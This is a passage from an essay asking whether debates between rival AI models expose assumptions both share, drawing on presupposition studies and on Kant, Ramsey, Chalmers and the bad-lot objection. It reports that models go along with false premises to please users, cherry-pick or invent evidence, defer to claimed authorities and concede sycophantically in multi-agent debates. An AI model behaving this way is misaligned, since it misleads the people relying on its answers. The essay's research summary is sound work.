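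Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, ran the largest of these tests. They collected about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into questions with five levels of presupposition. For the false claim that antibiotics cure colds, for instance, a user might simply ask whether they do, hint at believing that they do, refer to the evidence that they do, ask for an article in support, or demand one with citations. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, and its judgments matched those of humans well on a sample of about 400 replies.

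The main question was whether models do better with reasoning, the steps that some write out before they reply. Reasoning helped a little, raising overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, first with little or no reasoning and then with reasoning.

| Model | True claims, without | True claims, with | False claims, without | False claims, with |
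|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2 | 75.1 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0 | 77.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3 | 74.1 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

The two Qwen models became worse at confirming true claims as they became better at rejecting false ones, so part of their improvement may come from disagreeing with users more often, whether or not the claim is true.

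The 26% to 42% figures average over all five strengths, including the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so they make the models look better at handling presuppositions than they are. They also count a noncommittal reply to a false claim as a failure, which makes the models look worse. At the strongest level, where users demanded an article with citations, the reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged.

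Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43% it had selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts, and in about 12% it had made evidence up. They attribute this to the models treating agreement as what the user wants. If so, the same leading question tends to push several models towards the same false answer, and consulting more models will help less than their separate failure rates suggest.

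Models differ a lot in how often they reject false presuppositions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a politician had appeared at a rival party's conference, in some cases to give a magic show. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition 84% of the time, and Mistral-7B only 2%. Someone who put these questions to both models would usually have seen the correction, which is a point in favour of competition. But Sieker and colleagues chose falsehoods so blatant that they expected any person to reject them, and GPT-4o still accepted about one in ten.

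### Knowing better and not saying so

A model may fail to correct a false assumption in a question because it doesn't know the facts, or because the question didn't ask about them. To separate these explanations, Lachenmaier and colleagues asked directly about a party's position, then asked a question that assumed a position the party doesn't hold, such as whether voters had resented it. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, offer a sharper contrast. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, in five ways. When the question presupposed the falsehood, the model went along with it in 18 of 25 cases. When the prompt put the falsehood forward openly, the model made between one and four errors.

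- Presupposed in the question: 18 errors
- Appeal to what everybody believes: 4
- Invented source: 3
- False premise stated outright: 3
- Leading question: 1

In Davide and Collovà's own example, the question seems to differ between versions, although they say it was identical in all five and only the presentation of the falsehood changed. The presupposing version asks how many inhabitants London, capital of France, has, while the other versions ask for the truth about the disputed point itself. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of presupposing a falsehood from the effect of asking about something else. This hardly matters for rival models, because two models that argue over a question are always being asked about something other than its presupposition.

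The model seems to have had the right information. Davide and Collovà used a technique that translates a model's internal state at each layer into the words it ranks highest. In all 18 cases of presupposed falsehood, the true answer was among the top ten words somewhere in the later layers, although it didn't appear in the reply. They then took all 25 cases of this kind and erased the component of the internal state that corresponded to the false word. The model then gave the right answer in 11 of them, whereas erasing a random component of the same size corrected none. This is good evidence that the falsehood in the question was suppressing a correction the model could have made, at least in a model of this size.

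Openly stated false claims sometimes do more harm than this. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. It had no such effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models deferred less to a user who claimed to be an expert. Minerva's few errors with invented sources may therefore be a poor guide to larger models. A person who pastes one model's answer into another and describes it as verified may get agreement for that reason alone.

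### Agreement about things that don't exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families invent concepts in 17 subjects, including physics, law and philosophy. Each model wrote multiple-choice questions as if its concepts were real and marked one of four options as correct. The models then answered one another's questions. One question was which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist.

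Nothing makes any of the options right, so by chance the models would match the marked option about 25% of the time. They matched it 54% of the time, and 86% when the author had first written a paragraph about its invented concept, although the answering models never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and scored 35% and 55% respectively. Some of the agreement comes from ordinary clues, such as the marked option being the longest, but always picking the longest option would not have produced rates this high.

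The models could correct the false assumption only by refusing to answer, and they rarely did. On average, they answered about 89% of the questions that came without a paragraph and nearly all of those that came with one. Claude 3 Opus, the most sceptical model, still answered 44% and 87% respectively. The instructions were partly responsible, because they asked for only a letter. The models were better at spotting a fictional concept when asked directly whether it was real, much as Minerva did better when Davide and Collovà asked it for the truth.

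If one model answers that the Peterson interaction involves a neutrino and a neutron, and another answers that it involves a proton and an electron, a reader could ask both to explain their reasons, but both answers assume that the interaction exists.

### Assumptions that nobody can look up

All of these tests use factual presuppositions that can be checked. The experimenters knew that London is not the capital of France and that the Peterson interaction is made up, so they could count how often models failed to challenge these errors. Nobody can count failures this way when models accept that all moral claims have the same standing, because philosophers haven't settled whether that assumption is false.

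Models may do better with philosophical presuppositions than with these, because their training data includes philosophers' constant criticism of one another's questions. A user who asks for a discussion of moral realism also puts less pressure on a model than one who demands an article with citations. But I think the reason to expect models to do worse is stronger. Minerva could have corrected the question about London because it contained the true answer, which conflicted with the question's premise. If nearly all of a model's training text about a problem shares an assumption, the model may have no competing answer to find, however much it reasons.

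Stronger models have since replaced most of those in these tests. Sathyanathan and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot from December 2025, Minerva is far smaller than any leading model, and Zhou and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models probably know more facts and catch more false claims, but that wouldn't tell us much about presuppositions that don't depend on factual knowledge.

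A model that challenges questions more often will also challenge sound ones more often, as the Qwen results suggest. With factual claims, researchers can measure how often a model challenges sound questions and how often it accepts flawed ones, and look for a balance. With philosophical questions, a reader has to judge a corrective answer on its merits, as she would any other answer. If one of the two models in the dispute about moral realism had said that claims about cruelty and claims about modesty might differ in standing, she would not have known whether it was right, but she would have had a reason to ask.

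## Can a long dispute give away what both sides assume?

A dispute that neither side can win is some evidence that both sides assume something false. This evidence is usually weak and rarely shows which assumption is false, but it is the best reply to the worry that rival models will hide the mistakes they share. Rival answers can't expose a false assumption that all of them entail, but their failure to settle the dispute might. If the realist model and the anti-realist model have answered all of each other's arguments and neither has won, one possible reason is that something is wrong with the question.

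### Two proofs about the beginning of the world

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant reasoned this way in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He described four disputes, which he called antinomies, in which each side seems able to prove its view by refuting the other. The first is about whether the world had a beginning in time and has limits in space. The proofs about time go as follows.

- Suppose the world had no beginning. Then an infinite series of past states has run its course by today. But nobody and nothing can complete an infinite series, so the world must have had a beginning.
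- Suppose the world had a beginning. Then an empty time came before it. No moment of an empty time has anything about it that could make a thing start to exist then, so the world can't have had a beginning.

Kant admits that one side seems bound to be right, because surely the world either began or didn't. In *The Antinomy of Pure Reason*, his chapter on these disputes, he starts his answer with a comparison. A body may have no smell, and then it is false that it smells good and also false that it smells bad. If the choice is between smelling good and not smelling good, one description must be true, because odourless bodies fall under the second.

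Kant thinks "The world is infinite" and "The world is finite" are both false, just as "It smells good" and "It smells bad" are both false of something with no smell. Both claims about the world assume it has a size, so both treat it as a thing in itself, a complete whole that exists independently of anyone's experience. In his view, things in space and time are appearances, which exist only in experience. We can always look for an earlier event or a more distant region, but the series never exists as a finished whole, so it has no total size, finite or infinite.

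This is hard to see from the wording of the dispute, because "The world has no beginning" looks like a plain denial. According to Vanzo's *Kant's Treatment of the Mathematical Antinomies in the First Critique* (2005), Kant takes it to have the form "A is non-B", which still ascribes something to the world. Vanzo also discusses an apparent contradiction between this account and the one in Kant's later *Prolegomena*. If specialists have to work to tell whether two answers are exact contradictories, a reader comparing two chatbots' answers may easily get it wrong.

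Kant then turns the dispute into an argument. Let $W$ mean that the world is a whole that exists in itself, $F$ that it is finite and $I$ that it is infinite:

$$W \rightarrow (F \lor I), \quad \neg F, \quad \neg I \quad \Rightarrow \quad \neg W.$$

Kant argues that if the world were a whole existing in itself, it would be either finite or infinite. Each side has refuted the other, so it is neither, and therefore it is no such whole. He says the parties' success in refuting each other is "evidence that they are really quarrelling about nothing".

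The argument is valid, but it depends on both refutations being correct. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and certain that finite and infinite are the only possibilities for such a whole, should be at least 80% sure that $W$ is false. At 70% each, that minimum falls to 40%. The first proof is open to an obvious objection. In an infinite past, every event happened some finite time ago, so there was never a starting point from which the world had to get through infinitely many events. If that is right, the world may have had no beginning, in which case one side of the dispute was right.

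Kant didn't rely on the dispute alone, either. He had already argued on other grounds that things in space and time are appearances, and he offered the antinomy as an indirect proof for readers the first argument hadn't convinced. Before applying that doctrine to the dispute, he claimed only "a well-grounded suspicion" that the two sides share an illusion.

He did recommend provoking such conflicts deliberately, to find out whether the thing in dispute is an illusion, and he called this the sceptical method. He compared it to how wise legislators find defects in their laws by watching judges struggle to apply them. AI models make the method easy to use, since anyone can set two of them arguing in a minute. But Kant thought only philosophy about matters beyond all possible experience needed it. Mathematicians have proofs, scientists have experiments, and moral philosophers can see what their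 principles lead to in practice. The student who wonders whether to lie to her dying relative may therefore have better ways to test the advice she gets. The dispute about moral realism has no such test, which makes it more like Kant's dispute about the world.

### Ramsey's maxim

Kant's disputants can each refute the other's position. More often, neither side can decisively refute the other, and the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had a rule for that situation. In *Universals* (1925), Ramsey asked whether objects divide fundamentally into particulars, such as Socrates, and universals, such as wisdom. Bertrand Russell and the logician W. E. Johnson both thought so, but disagreed about how universals can appear in a statement. Johnson held that a universal can be the subject, as in "Unpunctuality is a fault". Russell held that it can't, and that the sentence really means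 that anyone who is unpunctual is reprehensible, which makes unpunctuality a predicate.

Ramsey considered the objections to each theory and found some forceful but none decisive. In such cases, he says, "it is a heuristic maxim" that the truth lies in a third possibility that nobody has thought of. We can find it only by rejecting "something assumed as obvious by both the disputants".

Ramsey thought that Russell and Johnson both assumed a basic difference between subject and predicate, so that when a statement joins two terms, one must function as the subject and the other as the predicate. In "Socrates is wise", Socrates is the subject. But "Wisdom is a characteristic of Socrates" has wisdom as its subject and, according to Ramsey, states exactly the same fact. So which term is the subject depends on the sentence we choose and tells us nothing about the nature of Socrates or of wisdom.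 If Ramsey is right, Russell and Johnson were arguing about a feature of grammar.

Ramsey didn't claim that this argument was "immediately conclusive", only that it threw doubt on the basis of the distinction and that the question needed re-examining. Many readers have taken him to deny any difference between particulars and universals. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ramsey's Legacy* reports that the philosopher Fraser MacBride makes a convincing case that this denial was no part of Ramsey's analysis. So even in the dispute for which Ramsey proposed the maxim, the result was a reason to reopen the question, and philosophers are still arguing about universals a century later.

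The maxim doesn't identify which shared assumption is wrong. Russell and Johnson also agreed, for instance, in classing relations, such as being taller than someone, together with qualities, such as being wise. Ramsey kept that assumption "for simplicity" and rejected the one about subjects and predicates. Their deadlock gave him no reason to choose between the two. His reason came from turning the sentence round, which he could have thought of even if Russell and Johnson had never disagreed. A stalemate between models would likewise give a reader a reason to examine what the models share, but no indication of where to start.

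### Dropping the disputed word

One shared assumption, that both sides mean the same thing by a word, is easier to test for. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) takes its first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being first to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then to one side, then behind. Once the parties distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

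For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He proposes the following test for whether a dispute is verbal.

1. Bar the parties from using the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without it on which they still disagree, and whose truth or falsity would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something real, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

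People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer pass the test, because without the word "murderer" they still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet". Chalmers also applies the test to free will. One philosopher says that we could have free will even if earlier events determine everything we do, and another denies it. Without the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone would be morally responsible in such a world. Or they may agree about what kind of responsibility is possible and differ only over how much of it deserves the name "free will". The result therefore depends on who is disagreeing, so what holds for two models may not hold for another two.

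A reader could try this on the dispute about moral realism by telling both models not to use "objective". The realist model might then write that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, and the anti-realist might deny it, which would be a real disagreement. Or the realist might write only that one person's approval can't make cruelty right. The anti-realist could accept that, and much of their dispute would disappear. Either way, each model would have to say what moral truths are supposed to be independent of, which would make the ambiguity in "objective" easy to see.

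Chalmers offers the test as a heuristic and describes an exception. If a language had only one moral word, such as "good", its speakers could not state a moral disagreement without it, though they might still have one. He thinks such cases are rare in English. As Cohnitz (2020) points out, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so a wrong diagnosis could end a real one. Chalmers remarks that almost every philosophical dispute has been called verbal at some point. He thinks more of them are substantive than Rudolf Carnap, the best-known advocate of this diagnosis, believed.

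### What a stalemate is worth

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a question is well framed, and then sees two models disagree about the answer. Models often disagree about well-framed questions. If they are just as likely to disagree when the framing is sound as when it isn't, she has learned nothing about the framing and should remain 80% confident.

A stalemate, in which the dispute continues although both sides have answered each other's arguments, may be different. Suppose it has a probability of 0.3 if the framing is sound and 0.6 if it is unsound. Then

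$$\Pr(\text{sound} \mid \text{stalemate}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.24}{0.36} \approx 0.67.$$

Her confidence falls from 80% to about 67%. The framing is still more likely right than wrong, but her chance of being wrong has risen from one in five to one in three, which might well justify spending half an hour on the question itself. If the dispute ends with a winner, her confidence should rise to $0.56/0.64$, or 87.5%.

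These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the ratio between 0.3 and 0.6. Questions can also stay open because they are hard. Geologists argued for about fifty years over whether continents move. Their framing was sound, but they lacked the sea-floor evidence that eventually persuaded most of them. In philosophy, where no such evidence is likely to arrive, good questions may produce stalemates almost as often as bad ones. If the probability of a stalemate under a sound framing is 0.55 instead of 0.3, her confidence falls only to about 79%. If disagreement in philosophy is as universal as the post on Leiter Reports claims, a stalemate is hardly any evidence that a question is bad.

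A second difficulty, specific to models, is that they learned philosophy from what philosophers wrote, including centuries of argument about realism. If a realist model and an anti-realist model get stuck, they may be repeating a human stalemate that the reader had already allowed for. They would then almost certainly get stuck whatever the merits of the question, so she shouldn't lower her confidence again. She would learn more from a stalemate between models on a question that few people have debated.

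### How disputes between models end

All of this assumes that the arguments determine how a dispute ends. Kant says the conflict must first "develop free and untrammelled". He also observes that whoever attacks last in these disputes appears to win, so a reader who stops after the realist model's turn may see a victory where one more reply would have shown a deadlock. Models also have habits that could decide how a dispute ends before the arguments do.

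On factual questions, one such habit is giving in. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that sycophancy, the tendency of models to be too agreeable, makes disagreements between them end before they reach a correct conclusion, and that the debates were less accurate than a single model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), models switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading one another's reasoning, and changing the prompt to reward correctness over agreement didn't appear to reduce these switches. Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish this conformity from two other ways exchanges go wrong, and find that the mixture varies from model to model.

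For philosophical questions, a study of opinions may be a better guide. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some committees were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mixed three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each model answered alone, then replied to the others. In each reply, it stated how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now chose.

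When given no instruction about tone, the models strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 65% to 92% of their replies, depending on the committee. Across the whole study, they strongly disagreed in 9 of 7,797 replies. Yet a model's final choice matched its first 92% to 97% of the time.

Some of this is probably models conceding politely and then carrying on as before, but the figures also include models that agreed on the answer from the start, so they had no reason to concede it. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the claim about boys and girls. Terra criticized two of Inkling's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both criticisms, rewrote its explanation and kept its answer. Each chain had only four or five replies, so the debates can't show what would happen if two models argued until they had nothing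 new to say.

Qian's clearest result is that instructions can change the tone of a discussion. When models were instructed to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason, strong agreement fell to between 10% and 19% of replies. Copies of Terra mostly moved to qualified agreement, while the mixed committees moved to qualified disagreement much more often. A user can therefore get more disagreement, or at least less emphatic agreement, by asking for it, whatever the merits of the question.

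The table shows how much habits matter if the earlier figures hold but the arguments decide only one dispute in ten. In the other nine, the models either always settle, because one of them gives way, or always hold firm. For each case, the table gives the chance of a stalemate and how confident a reader who started at 80% should be, after a stalemate, that the framing is sound.

| What decides the ending | Chance of a stalemate | Confidence after a stalemate | Confidence after a settlement |
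|---|---|---|---|
| Always the arguments | 36.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Usually a habit of giving way | 3.6% | 66.7% | 80.5% |
| Usually a habit of holding firm | 93.6% | 79.5% | 87.5% |

If models tend to give way, a stalemate is as informative as before, but the reader will almost never see one. Nearly every dispute will end in a settlement, which is hardly any evidence that the question was a good one. GPT-5's victory over Claude Opus 4.1 in the exchange about moral realism could be a settlement of this kind. If models tend to hold firm, stalemates will be common and the reader will learn almost nothing from them.

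Instructions create the same problem. A reader who tells both models never to concede will get a stalemate, and one who tells them to look for common ground will probably get a settlement. Either way, she learns little about the framing. She would do better to give no instruction about the outcome, ask each model which of the other's arguments it can't answer, and let them continue until the arguments start to repeat.

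## What if the right option is on nobody's list?

If nobody has listed the right option, models can rank the listed ones perfectly and still recommend a wrong one. A reader has some reason to look for an option both sides missed if the dispute ends in a stalemate, but not if one side clearly wins. A clear win may leave her confident in an answer that is only better than the other options listed.

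Suppose you hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You can think of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are both hallucinating and losing your memory, or the cheese has come to life. You shouldn't believe the prank explanation even though it is the best of the three, because a more likely one, a mouse, isn't on the list.

### The best of a bad lot

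Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* uses the cheese to illustrate a problem with inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available theory best explains the evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen points out in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that we can compare only the theories somebody has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot".

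To believe a theory, you have to think it more likely true than not. Knowing that it beats its rivals isn't enough for that. You also need a prior belief that the truth is probably among the theories you compared, and the comparison can't supply it. Let $L$ mean that the list contains the true theory, and let $T$ be the best theory on the list. Then

$$\Pr(T) = \Pr(L) \times \Pr(T \mid L) \le \Pr(L).$$

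A debate between models can change only $\Pr(T \mid L)$. A reader who is 95% sure that $T$ is true if the list contains the truth, but only 40% sure that the list does contain it, should be 38% confident in $T$. However well the debate goes, she can't get above 40% without some reason to think the list is more likely to contain the truth.

Van Fraassen considers the reply that humans have a natural gift for thinking of the right theories. He answers that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, which gives us little reason to think our guesses about quarks or universals are right. There is even less reason to credit AI models with this gift in philosophy, because they learned to produce the kinds of theory that people had already written down.

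He also considers the reply that we often have to choose. A princess must open one of several doors, and there are tigers behind all but one. Her choice shows that she thinks her door is no worse than the others, but not that she expects to survive. Similarly, the student with the dying relative has to say something, and she can follow the best advice available without believing it is right.

Some philosophers think the objection fails. According to Dellsén, Jonah Schupbach argues that any form of inference gives bad results from bad material, so the fault lies with the list. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would let people infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which usually means late in an inquiry. On either view, someone reading a debate between models still has to find out whether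 the list is good. Ethics may not have reached a late stage. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that non-religious ethics had barely begun, because open disbelief in God had only recently become common.

Iranzo (2001) argues in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* that the justification for believing an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with rivals. That seems right about the cheese. The prank is implausible on its own, and that should make you think again. The leading theories in ethics also have consequences that most people find hard to accept. This may be a sign that something is missing from the list, or that the truth about ethics is hard to accept.

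### What Darwin didn't think of

Van Fraassen's objection shows that the truth might be missing from a list. Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that it often has been, because past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when their evidence supported those alternatives about as well.

One of his cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, pangenesis. Darwin proposed that every cell throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply and collect in the reproductive organs. They then pass to the offspring and direct its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, and Darwin thought it also explained how parents pass on traits they acquire during life. Some gemmules could lie dormant for generations, which explained why a child may resemble a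 distant ancestor.

In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body causes the child's body to be as it is. He didn't consider that the two might be alike because they share a cause, the hereditary material that passes down the generations, as in modern genetics. He had plenty of time to think of it, since he first formulated the theory in the 1840s and published it in 1868, according to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010).

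Stanford infers that today's scientists probably miss serious alternatives too, since their imaginations are no better than Darwin's. He thinks the danger is greatest for things far from everyday observation. Votsis, reviewing Stanford's book, objects that its main evidence, three theories of heredity, is too small a sample to support a claim about science in general.

Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, object that other biologists never accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that it explained the facts better than earlier attempts, but complained that "not one" of its elements "can be admitted as proven". Biologists wanted evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said, beyond the fact that they would explain heredity. So they avoided Darwin's error even though they hadn't thought of the right theory either.

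This is an encouraging story about biology, but philosophers mostly support their moral theories the way Darwin supported his, by showing how much they explain.

Novick and Scholl note that Francis Galton presented his cousin Darwin with a common-cause theory, and Darwin still failed to recognize it as a serious competitor. So a rival may name the missing option without getting it taken seriously.

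### Does good ranking require a good list?

Peter Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, replied that the bad lot objection undermines itself. Someone who raises it accepts that scientists rank theories reliably and doubts only that the true one is among them. But ranking depends on background beliefs. A detective who is wrong about how quickly a poison works may suspect the wrong people. Scientists who rank theories reliably must therefore have largely true background beliefs. Those beliefs were once theories on a list too, so scientists must have been good at getting true theories onto their lists.

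Dellsén answers that a "reliable" ranking can mean one that matches the evidence or one that matches the truth. In the long dispute over whether continents move, the geologists who at first ranked fixed continents higher arguably followed the evidence, and they were wrong. Because evidence can mislead, someone can rank well by the evidence while holding badly mistaken background beliefs. Ranking well by the truth does require largely true background beliefs, but the objection includes no concession that scientists do this.

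Lipton also suggested comparing a theory with its own denial. Since one of the two must be true, no option can be missing. Dellsén tests this with the example of a burglary. You come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. "Someone broke in" explains the mess, but "nobody broke in" explains nothing, so there is no rival explanation to compare. Similarly, in ethics, "utilitarianism is false" may well be true, but the student can't use it to decide what to say to her relative.

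Lipton's main reply is stronger for science than for ethics. Engines run and vaccines work, which is some reason to think that scientists' background beliefs are largely true. In ethics the background consists mostly of our judgements about particular cases and principles. If these are largely right, a theory that fits them well probably came from a decent list. But people have confidently held moral judgements that were badly wrong. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and anyone who tested moral theories against that judgement would have given lower ratings to theories that condemned slavery. Two models that learned their moral judgements from the same books may likewise agree about which theory is best because they share the same mistaken judgements.

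### Two models that agree on what to do

The theory menu in ethics is the standard short list of theories that people expect an answer to come from. It usually contains deontology, consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes) and virtue ethics (acting as a person of good character would). Two models that differ over which theory is most likely to be true may still agree on everything that affects the decision.

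Suppose a town must either drain a marsh to build houses (X) or leave it alone (Y). There are three theories on the menu. On a common scale, they favour X over Y by 2, by 1 and by −1, so the third theory favours leaving the marsh. Models A and B have different credences in the theories, meaning degrees of confidence that they are true. Each multiplies every theory's verdict by its credence and adds up the results:

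$$A: \; 0.5(2) + 0.3(1) + 0.2(-1) = 1.1$$

$$B: \; 0.2(2) + 0.5(1) + 0.3(-1) = 0.6$$

A rates the first theory most likely and B the second, but both totals are positive, so both models recommend draining the marsh. With these verdicts, a model would need more than 50% confidence in the third theory to recommend anything else.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the true theory is one neither model has considered, and that it favours Y by 10, perhaps because it gives great weight to something the listed theories ignore. The other credences shrink by a fifth to make room.

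| Theory | X's advantage over Y | A's credence | B's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Third | −1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Unlisted | −10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Expected advantage of X** | | **−1.12** | **−1.52** |

Both models now recommend leaving the marsh alone, and they would have done so with much less credence in the unlisted theory. A switches once that credence passes 9.9%, and B switches at 5.7%. The models could have debated which listed theory is most likely for days without bringing up the unlisted one.

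The calculation assumes that we can measure different theories' verdicts on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt. The result also depends on the choice of 10. If the unlisted theory favoured Y by only 2, neither model would change its recommendation. And if we allowed stakes of any size, a theory with a one-in-a-million chance of being true could determine every decision if its stakes were large enough. So the example shows only that two models can agree on an act because of what they both leave out, and it doesn't justify inventing an alarming theory and acting on it.

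### Do unknown theories cancel out?

The natural objection is that an unlisted theory might as easily favour draining the marsh by 10. If we know nothing about a theory, we have no reason to expect it to point one way rather than the other, and the two possibilities cancel. Let $r$ be the probability that the unlisted theory, if true, favours Y. A's expected advantage for X is then

$$0.8(1.1) + 0.2\,[10(1-r) - 10r] = 2.88 - 4r.$$

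At $r = 0.5$ this is 0.88, so A goes back to recommending X. A would recommend Y only if $r$ were above 0.72, and B only if it were above 0.62. So a slight suspicion about the direction of the unknown theory is not enough to change either recommendation, at least with these stakes.

This is a good objection when we don't know which way an unlisted theory would lean, but sometimes we have some idea. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that almost every past society committed serious wrongs without recognizing them, so ours probably does too. His argument is much like Stanford's, applied to ethics. In many of the wrongs of the past, people gave too little weight to the interests of slaves, foreigners, women or animals. If draining the marsh harms creatures that the listed theories barely count, an unlisted theory is more likely to object to the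 harm than to welcome it. Perhaps we see a pattern only because we judge the past by our own standards, but it would take a strange reading of history to conclude that people have usually cared too much about those they harmed.

The calculation also omits an advantage of leaving the marsh alone for now. If the town might learn more, it can wait and still drain the marsh next year, whereas a drained marsh would be hard to restore.

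Even if the possibilities cancel exactly, the unlisted theory is still worth thinking about. With an even split, A should see a 10% chance that an unlisted theory is true and favours Y by 10. Learning this in time would save the town 10, so the chance to learn it is worth 10% of 10, or 1. Learning which of the listed theories is true would change A's decision only if it were the third. A gives that a 16% chance, and the change would save only 1, so the chance to learn it is worth 0.16. On these numbers, the unasked question is worth about six times as much as the one the models are debating. It is also much harder to answer, since nobody knows where to look for an unlisted theory.

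### Anscombe and the word "ought"

A missing theory may leave a larger gap than the single table row that the marsh example suggests. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe claimed that the differences between the well-known English moral philosophers since the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick were of little importance. Those philosophers would have disagreed. W. D. Ross, for instance, had attacked utilitarians for ignoring the duty to keep promises.

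Anscombe argued that all of them left open the possibility that killing an innocent person could be right if enough depended on it. Ross believed in many duties but thought any of them could be outweighed. The older Jewish and Christian tradition had held that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Anscombe, a Catholic, thought this difference mattered far more than anything the English philosophers argued about. The word "consequentialism" comes from her paper, and she applied it more widely than people do now.

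She also attacked the question itself. In her view, the moral use of "ought" and "obligation" comes from a time when people thought of morality as a law given by God, and most of the philosophers who used the words no longer believed in that lawgiver. She compared this to a society that kept using the word "criminal" after it had abolished and forgotten its criminal courts. She advised philosophers to drop these words, if they could, and to ask whether an act is unjust or untruthful. She also thought they needed a better account of intention, action and character before moral philosophy could be worth doing.

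Two models that debate whether the student morally ought to tell her relative the truth both use the moral "ought" that Anscombe rejected. If she is right, neither answer means what it seems to mean, much as neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer to whether a meeting had a quorum if the meeting never took place.

She may have been wrong about "ought". A word's origin doesn't settle its current meaning. For example, we still talk about sunrise, although we know the earth turns. Philosophers have also offered accounts of obligation that need no lawgiver, such as accounts based on the reasons people have. Her claim that the English philosophers hardly differed depends on treating absolute prohibitions as the main issue. The difference between Ross and a utilitarian is large for someone wondering whether to break a promise for a slightly better result.

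Absolute prohibitions were not an unconceived alternative either, since Anscombe knew them from her church. Aristotle had also done ethics without the modern moral "ought" long before. These ideas were missing only from the debate in the universities she was criticizing, and someone with other commitments had to bring them in. Her paper helped revive virtue ethics, which is now a standard ethical theory. It is usually presented as another answer to the question of what one ought to do, which she wanted philosophers to stop asking.

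### When nobody has the word

Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Epistemic Injustice*, describes people who lack the concept they need to say what is wrong. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there groped her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She became ill from the strain and eventually quit. When the unemployment office asked why she had left, she didn't know how to explain and wrote that it was for personal reasons. The office turned down her claim for benefit. A group of women who met to discuss her case found that they had all had similar experiences, and because there was no name for what had happened to them, they settled on "sexual harassment".

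Two models with the whole written record up to 1974 could disagree about Wood's claim. One might say that the state should pay only people who had good cause to leave their jobs, and the other that personal reasons can be good cause. If they argued well, the reader would learn something about unemployment benefit. But if both described the professor's behaviour as flirting, neither would have said what was wrong with it.

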